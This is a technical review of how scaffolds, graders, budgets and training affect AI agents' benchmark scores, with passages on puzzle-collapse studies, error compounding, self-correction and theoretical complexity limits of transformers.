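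τ-bench's grader held up better. It checks the final state of the customer database, and it gave zero to altered versions of a successful run in which the format was right but the content was wrong. Zhang and colleagues then classified the graders of nine benchmarks and found only one, their own, that relied purely on form and self-reports. For about half of these, they read the grader's code without running it. A benchmark that grades real outcomes can also do it badly, for example with tests that accept wrong code, so this count says little about how accurate the other eight are.

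### Crossings with more models and scaffolds

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 under two scaffolds on the 731 public coding tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The percentages below come from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 |
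| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |

Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line. The full-size model led the smallest by 13.1 points under Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 under Codex, so most of the small model's apparent weakness depended on the scaffold. The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons between companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% under Terminus-2, about 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 led by about 4 points in the developers' own reported figures.

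In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, crossing ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office, data and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores under the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 under Goose to 65.1 under OpenCode. Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. The missing tool was only part of the problem, because Qwen also often failed to turn what it had read into finished work.

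By this decomposition, models account for about 51% of the variation in the published averages, scaffolds for 11%, and interactions and noise together for 38%. Without Qwen, the figures are 71%, 11% and 17%. A single unusual model can therefore account for much of an interaction, and a claim such as "scaffolds explain a tenth of the variance" applies only to the set tested. Yao and colleagues ran each task once per model-scaffold pairing, so interactions cannot be separated from noise in their data.

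In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five downloadable models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, so they could separate the effects of model and scaffold from variation between repeats. On average, the models accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffolds for 12%, interactions for 12%, and differences between repeats for 18%. On two of the four kinds of task, they also checked whether each run had produced an answer. Scaffolds differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often they delivered one, but on the questions that every scaffold had answered, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the scaffolds' effect on those tasks therefore came from whether they delivered an answer to grade.

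Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose components they could switch off separately, to find out which ones matter. Without the component that summarises old messages, Qwen3.6 ran out of context in 67 of 72 web-browsing runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. A reader who saw only the 5% could easily conclude that the model can't handle long tasks.

Interactions between model and scaffold are just as large in scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models under both Claude Code and Codex on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher under Claude Code than under Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower. The two scaffolds differ by less than 0.1 points when averaged over the four models, so reporting only the average would hide these effects.

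Their paper nevertheless names three weaknesses that recur across agents, including a limited ability to correct their own scientific mistakes. Testing models under different scaffolds makes it less likely that one scaffold is responsible, but a single grader, GPT-5.6 Sol running under Codex, scored everything. The same pairing also ranked first, with 57.38 against 57.31 for the runner-up. The grader did not know which model it was judging, but only a second grader could show whether it favours work like its own or misses good work of another kind.

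### What a full crossing can establish

Variance shares, like correlations, describe only differences between scores. If every pairing fails, they cannot show whether the cause is a limit common to all models or an artefact common to all runs. Telling these apart requires looking at the individual scores and finding out whether anything can pass the tasks.

The best evidence for a model-level deficit is a model that fails under every scaffold and grader while other models pass the same tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under each of four scaffolds, and its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro come close to this standard. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two to six under each scaffold, including DeepSeek's own. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 to 38 under the same four, so neither the scaffolds nor the grader made the tasks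 impossible. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored between 52% and 63% on a benchmark of general command-line work, so it could operate the scaffolds. The result still needs to be tested with a second grader and a second set of hard tasks.

Kimi K3 is a less clear case in the same study. It solved 11% of the hard tasks under OpenHands and 29% under openJiuwen. Several times it sent an editing command without the text to insert, and OpenHands stops an agent that repeats a failing command. The faulty command is a weakness of the model, but its effect on the score depends on the scaffold. Even under openJiuwen, Kimi K3 was far behind GPT-6 Astra, so its low score may be partly due to the model itself.

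Harness-Bench may show a deficit that many models share. Each of the 70 pairings of model and scaffold earned full credit on only 17% to 36% of the general tasks, although Yao and colleagues had checked that a reference solution gets full credit on every task. In a sample of runs, the most common errors were failures of verification. In one task on company policy, 64 of the 70 pairings made the right main decisions, but 21 of those 64 left out an exception they were supposed to cite. No single scaffold can explain a pattern this broad. A strict grader could explain part of it, since missing one requirement loses full credit, and nobody has scored the same outputs with a different grader.

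Even a complete crossing would not show what inside the model causes a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra may differ in architecture, size, training data and fine-tuning, and α(m) combines the effects of all of these. A deficit shared by ten models is just as ambiguous, because their architectures and their training are probably both broadly similar. "Every scaffold" also means only those that somebody has tried, and most of them use the same basic loop of model calls and tool calls. To separate the possible causes, researchers have to change the training or the network while keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

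## Experiments that change the budget, the prompt or the training

Researchers can also keep the network's design fixed and change how much text a model may write, what its prompt contains or how its developer trained it. As with the benchmark retests, one success by a network of the same design, run in the stated way, refutes a claimed architectural limit. A failure that persists proves much less, because a stronger change might have worked.

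If retraining a model does not remove a failure, that is only weak evidence that the failure is architectural, unless the retraining method usually fixes failures that come from training. Suppose a failure is equally likely to be architectural or to come from training. If the method would fix 30% of failures that come from training, and it does not fix this one, the probability that the failure is architectural rises only from 50% to 59%. If the method would fix 90% of them, the probability would rise to 91%.

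What a success rules out depends on what the researchers changed.

| Change | What stays fixed | What follows if the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or scaffold | Weights and network design | The model could already do the task |
| Budget, such as room for more reasoning | Weights and network design | Any limit applies only to the smaller budget |
| Training | Network design | The old model may have had a deficit, but not an architectural limit |

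The model must also do the work itself. If a new scaffold does the hard part, as ComtradeBench's original scaffold did, a better score is not evidence of what the model can do.

### An agent that rewrites another agent's software

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, changed only the software. Their system, AIDE², began with AIDE₀, a simplified version of the AIDE scaffold. At each step, a second agent read the current version's code and results and proposed a rewrite, which the system kept only if it scored higher on hidden test data. Over eight days, the system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Every version ran on Gemini 3 Flash with the same budget in dollars, so neither a better model nor more spending could explain the improvement.

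The team then tested three versions on four benchmarks that it had not used to choose the rewrites. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85. For comparison, the team included a commercial agent that its company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. The table gives each mean score with its standard error.

| Benchmark | Model | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
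| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | Gemini 3 Flash | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench (22 competitions) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | GPT-5.4 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

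Each row uses one model throughout, so differences within a row come from the software or from chance. AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, by 2.6 to 7.4 standard errors of the difference. Its lead over the commercial agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The two perform about equally on MLE-bench and FML-Bench, and the WeatherBench result comes from only three runs of each agent.

The rows use three different models, so the rewrites evidently help models other than Gemini 3 Flash. But the four gains may share one cause. AIDE₀ put the full history of its earlier attempts into every prompt, while AIDE₈₅ used a short summary. By the end of a run, this made prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Five of AIDE₀'s FML-Bench runs stopped early because of errors related to the context window. Shortening the prompts could by itself have raised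 all four scores, just as a shared artefact can lower them all. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components of the final agent drive its performance.

They also compared AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ using three models on two of the benchmarks, with a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, above the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀ (1796). On MLE-bench, however, Fable 5 gained no more than one standard error from AIDE₈₅. The rewrites may mostly make up for weaknesses that Fable 5 does not have, or there may have been little room left for improvement.

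One failure that might look like a trait of the model also became less common. In a separate test, agents wrote faster code for graphics chips, and the team checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. AIDE₀'s code crashed or lost most of its speed advantage in 55% of 38 cases. With the same model, AIDE₈₅'s code did so in 32%. The rewrites therefore seem to have removed some of these failures, and the rest could come from either the software or the model.

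### Four puzzles with the same collapse

The best-known dispute about a shared failure began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published a study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
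- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

On all four puzzles, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

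In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the tests. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet the study included such cases and scored every model as failing them. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000.

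That objection explains less than it first seemed to. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models rewrote the whole list after every move, which would have limited them to six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong, and argued instead that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

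In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all succeeded. This shows that they could produce the method, but carrying it out for 32,767 moves is a different task. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data.

A revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models' accuracy still collapsed. On Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far too early for the output limit to be responsible. The models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. DeepSeek-R1 also still collapsed when the randomness was removed from its choice of words. That check does not rule out an accumulation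 of small errors, because a model without randomness can still make mistakes.

### One test format and several causes

In all four puzzles, the model had to write out every move in one response, and a single illegal move meant failure. This format alone makes accuracy collapse as solutions get longer. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and never recovers from an error, would solve Tower of Hanoi in 73% of attempts with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. At the same accuracy per move, any other puzzle with solutions of these lengths would produce the same curve, whatever kind of thinking it required.

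Compounding cannot explain everything, however. A 5% success rate on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle corresponds to getting only 76% of moves right, which suggests real difficulty with the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first Hanoi error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. The similar curves therefore had at least three causes: impossible puzzles, long solutions with no tolerance for error, and trouble with some short puzzles.

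The later paper *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on River Crossing puzzles that can be solved. With a four-person boat, the model solved even the puzzle with 100 pairs, which takes about 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs but a three-person boat, which leaves few sequences of moves that work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

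Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked the model for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each response short. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, performance got worse, and the pair often moved disks back and forth without making progress. The researchers concluded that the failure was partly a limitation of "cognition".

A more drastic change removed the failure four months later. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked it for only one move. Their software repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded responses that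 were too long or in the wrong format.

If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the correct answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model makes one error in 1,000 calls, the probability of a perfect solution is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ without voting and 99.9% with a margin of three votes. The scaffold stored the position and counted the votes, but the model worked out every move. The earlier collapse on Tower of Hanoi was therefore not an architectural limit for transformers run in this way. It could still be one for a model that must write the whole solution in one response, although later results make that less plausible at moderate sizes. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5 mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi problems unaided and 91% with a planning scaffold.

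### Long tasks and small errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the same problem with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, kept the total correct for 15 turns in fewer than half its attempts.

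If every step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error fails the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The longest task that a model can complete with probability s therefore has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
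| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a benchmark of single steps, but it would let a model complete tasks ten times longer. A small improvement in training could turn near-total failure on a long benchmark into frequent success, so a model with a very low score may be close to being able to do the task.

The formula fails when the chance of an error depends on earlier answers. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers grew. Sinha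 and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may add another mistake to a history full of them.

Self-conditioning on wrong answers cannot lower the probability of a perfect run, because a perfect run contains none. It matters more for research agents, which can keep working for hours after a mistake. It is also more direct evidence that the error rate rises during a run than Albayaydh and colleagues' comparison of short and long tasks.

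Reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. This could be because their training rewarded correct results or because the software deleted their earlier reasoning. In models without reasoning, removing the earlier answers from the prompt helped, while telling the models to check their work helped only partly.

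Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 did at most six without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120 with it, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models and "not inherent properties of transformers".

### When errors are not independent

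pⁿ is also misleading when steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets 99 of them right 99.9% of the time but the other only 30% of the time. Using its average accuracy of 99.2% as p gives a 45% chance of completing the task, but the true figure is 27%. If the model always makes the same mistake on the hard step, voting with a required lead of three votes lowers its accuracy there from 30% to about 7%.

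*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping. It gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models got most moves right almost every time, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Tower of Hanoi had no comparable steps, which explains why voting had worked there. The hard steps differed between models, so the puzzle alone does not explain why they were hard.

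Pushkin and Abbé then let the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes for the next move disagreed, and combined the forecasts made from neighbouring positions. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%. A researcher who stopped when voting failed could have mistaken a correctable error for a limit of the model.

Errors can also build up together. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. They found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results badly. In their model, small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over the text, and a wrong token appears once their sum crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task c and two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which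 an error can go. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

If accuracy is 90% at length 100, this formula predicts 44% at length 200 and 13% at length 400, while a constant error rate would give 81% and 66%. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even though nothing changes at the point where it falls. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. They assume that some setting of the weights would do each task perfectly, given enough precision and intermediate steps. They attribute the errors to weights that are slightly off, not to a limit of the architecture.

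### Errors in a model's own answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined whether models correct mistakes that are already in the text. Tsui placed the same error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after an error of its own)/(accuracy after the user's error).

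The 14 open models without reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%, meaning that their correction rate was that much lower for their own errors than for the user's. For example, a model with this blind spot that corrects 60% of the user's errors would correct only 21.3% of its own. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the models corrected many of the same errors when these seemed to come from the user.

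When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The weights were the same, so the models already had the ability to correct these mistakes. But because the test sets contain only wrong answers, they cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when the same errors appeared in a user's message. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

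The blind spot resembles the missing self-checking loop that Fei and colleagues describe, but their agents often noticed the flaw. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests.

### Training that worked and training that did not

Tsui suspected that the blind spot came from the examples developers use for fine-tuning. In five common collections of ordinary answers, the typical example contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

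To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76%.

| Test set | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy after its own error, before | Accuracy after its own error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 83% | 9% | At most 17% | 62% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 35% | At most 3% | 36% |
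| Harder mathematics | 89% | 21% | At most 11% | 23% |

The upper bounds in the fourth column follow from the definition of the blind spot, since accuracy after a user's error cannot exceed 100%. They show that the model became better at correcting its own errors, so the ratio did not improve merely because the model got worse at correcting users' errors. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit. The network's design stayed the same, so an architectural limit did not cause the failures that disappeared. But this was a small chat model answering short questions, and the result does not show that similar training would make a research agent repair its reports.

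Training left the blind spot in place in one mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their developers trained them to reason, then fine-tuned them so that one model could answer with or without reasoning, but this training did not specifically target self-correction. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after only 4.5% of its own errors. With the same weights, adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

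Even a well-chosen training method can fail by chance. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained ten copies of a Mamba model on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks, changing only the random seed. The copies differed greatly in how well they handled larger puzzles. If a method succeeds with one seed in five, three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

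## Proofs and experiments about network architecture

Theorists have proved several limits on transformers that hold for every setting of the weights, which a training experiment cannot establish. Each theorem assumes a precisely defined network that runs in a precisely defined way, and most research agents run differently.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth for all input lengths n and a number of gates at most polynomial in n.

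The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers that store each number in at most about log n bits, up to a constant factor. Everything such a transformer can decide in a single pass lies in TC⁰. Each layer processes all positions at once. Its main operation is a weighted average over the input, and threshold circuits can add up n short numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, and fifty layers make a circuit fifty times as deep, however long the input is. The argument holds for any weights, so the limit applies however the transformer is trained.

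Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. Transformers are fast to train because they process all positions at once, and Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They list problems that such a transformer cannot solve exactly under standard assumptions, including systems of linear equations, the satisfiability of logical formulas and AI planning.

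### Five objects and a long series of swaps

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is simple enough for a child to understand. Five objects start in a row, and pairs of them are swapped one after another. The task is to work out where each object ends up.

| Step | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
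| Swap positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Swap positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two in the opposite order gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

There are only 120 arrangements, so a person can solve the problem by remembering the current one and updating it n times. A faster way is to merge neighbouring steps in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of this depth can solve when each gate has at most two inputs.

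In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects as they are swapped is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant-depth threshold circuits, which define the class TC⁰, could do it, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) states that, as a consequence, no family of transformers with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve this problem at every input size unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Shallow circuits are enough for four objects or fewer because the task breaks down into a few stages of counting. With two objects, for example, it is enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd.

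The difficulty extends to random sequences, not just rare, specially constructed ones. Suppose a shallow circuit were right on 60% of random sequences, where each step can be any rearrangement of the five objects. To solve a particular sequence, we could disguise it by inserting a random rearrangement and its reverse between each pair of steps, merging each with the step next to it, and adding a random step at the end. The disguised sequence is completely random, but undoing the added final step in its result gives the original answer. Taking the most common answer over many disguises would then solve any sequence almost surely. So if no shallow circuit can solve every sequence, none can stay above 60% accuracy on random ones as they get longer.

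However, the theorem gives no length at which a real model would fail. If each layer could carry out one round of merging, a 32-layer transformer could handle 2³² swaps, or more than four billion. If each round took four layers, the same model could handle only 256.

### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is still an assumption

Nobody appears to have proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described the separation it relied on as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* called superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits a central open problem and noted that strong bounds are missing even at depth three. In November, *The Lagrangian Brain* still stated its theorem conditionally.

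These dates matter because AI systems have recently settled old questions in complexity theory within weeks of one another. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results from an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. None of the headings lists a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

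A result reported in December is more relevant here. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), two mathematicians found the first superlinear lower bound for ordinary circuits inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. It shows that the number of gates needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the input. This bound cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹ by itself, because a shallow circuit can compare all pairs of items at once, which puts the problem inside TC⁰. But a separation may be closer than this suggests. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the classes would be separated by a bound only slightly stronger than the known ones for threshold circuits, if it held for a problem like that of the five objects.

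Experts' wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker support for it than it used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but OpenAI's model proved in November that it is 9/4. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the argument about five objects would fail. Transformers might still be unable to do the task, since theorists conjecture that one-pass transformers cannot solve everything in TC⁰, but showing that they can't do it would require a different proof.

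For a weaker kind of transformer, a limit can be proved without assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a theorem that transformers with constant precision, in which every arithmetic operation is rounded, lie within AC⁰. Circuits in this class also have constant depth but use only AND, OR and NOT gates. If each entry in a list means either "swap the first two objects" or "do nothing", the final arrangement shows whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Determining this is the PARITY problem, which mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot solve at every length. These transformers therefore cannot track the objects. This is an established architectural limit in the strict sense, for one pass and inputs of unlimited length. Any weights that do compute PARITY in one pass must rely on finer arithmetic than this model allows.

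### What written steps add

The limit on tracking objects disappears if the model can write out its work. It writes down the new arrangement after each swap, so the next step requires only that arrangement and the next swap. At ten tokens per step, a thousand swaps take about 10,000 tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate tokens. Let t(n) be that number for an input of length n, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can then solve. Apart from logarithmic factors on the right,

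TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

where TIME(s) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about s steps. The left side means that a transformer can imitate such a machine by writing one token per step. The right side means that writing tokens cannot give it unlimited power, because a machine can imitate the transformer in turn.

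| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | All problems that need a fixed number of states, including the five objects |
| About n² | Also whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

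A logarithmic number of tokens hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which it does. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised way of rescaling the numbers between layers. They prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. Very long chains may also take too much computation to be practical. High precision isn't essential, however. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result that transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers can also solve inherently serial problems by writing intermediate steps.

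### From one pass to an agent

The conditions of the one-pass theorem differ from those of a research agent in almost every respect.

| Condition | One-pass theorem | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Same number of layers for every input length | One model, which its developer can replace with a deeper one |
| Precision | About log n bits | A fixed number of bits |
| Input length | Unlimited, with failure guaranteed only at some large n | Up to the context window |
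| Steps | One pass, then the answer | One pass for every token, with tool calls in between |
| Success | Correct on every input | Good enough to pass the grader |

The agent is weaker than the theorem assumes only in its precision. The number of steps makes the greatest difference. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal write that letting the model condition on its previous output "would violate our formal setup", and an agent does this with every token. The bound depends entirely on the constant depth of a single pass, but feeding the output back in n times produces a computation whose depth grows with n.

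Files and tools further extend what an agent can do. A file can hold the current arrangement of the five objects when the context window is full. An agent can also write a short program that applies a million swaps, so the network only has to write the program correctly. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even without tools, a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The remaining limits, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, apply to every computer, not just transformers.

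The theorem concerns formally defined planning problems that a network must answer at once, so the inclusion of "AI planning" on the 2022 list does not explain why some agents plan experiments badly.

### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is the best-known attempt to prove a limit on agents themselves. In a transformer, attention takes about N²·d operations for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the prompt is about. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. They argue that if a task requires more operations than the model performs, the model can only get it right by accident.

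Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that more computing time makes additional problems solvable. By extension, they argue that one agent cannot in general verify another's solution, because verification can be harder than the task. For example, an agent would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about 10¹⁷ others to confirm by brute force that it is the shortest.

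Press coverage went further than the paper. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, described the argument as a purported proof of a limit that agents will never surpass.

The main gap in the argument is that N²·d is the number of operations for one token, whereas the time hierarchy theorem applies to the whole computation. By Sikka and Sikka's own count, a reply as long as the prompt takes on the order of N³·d operations, and a longer reply takes more. Their first example is listing every string of k tokens. With two possible tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, so a complete list has 10,240 tokens and the model makes a separate pass for each. "Hallucination Stations" does not discuss an earlier proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) that a polynomial number of tokens is enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time, including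 those that take n³ steps.

Even for a single pass, counting operations does not establish the limit they describe. Their second example, multiplying two n × n matrices, takes about n³ steps. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so if the prompt includes them, N is at least 2n². N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, so the model performs enough operations. One pass lacks depth, the ability to do many steps one after another, but matrix multiplication needs little of it because every entry of the result can be computed separately.

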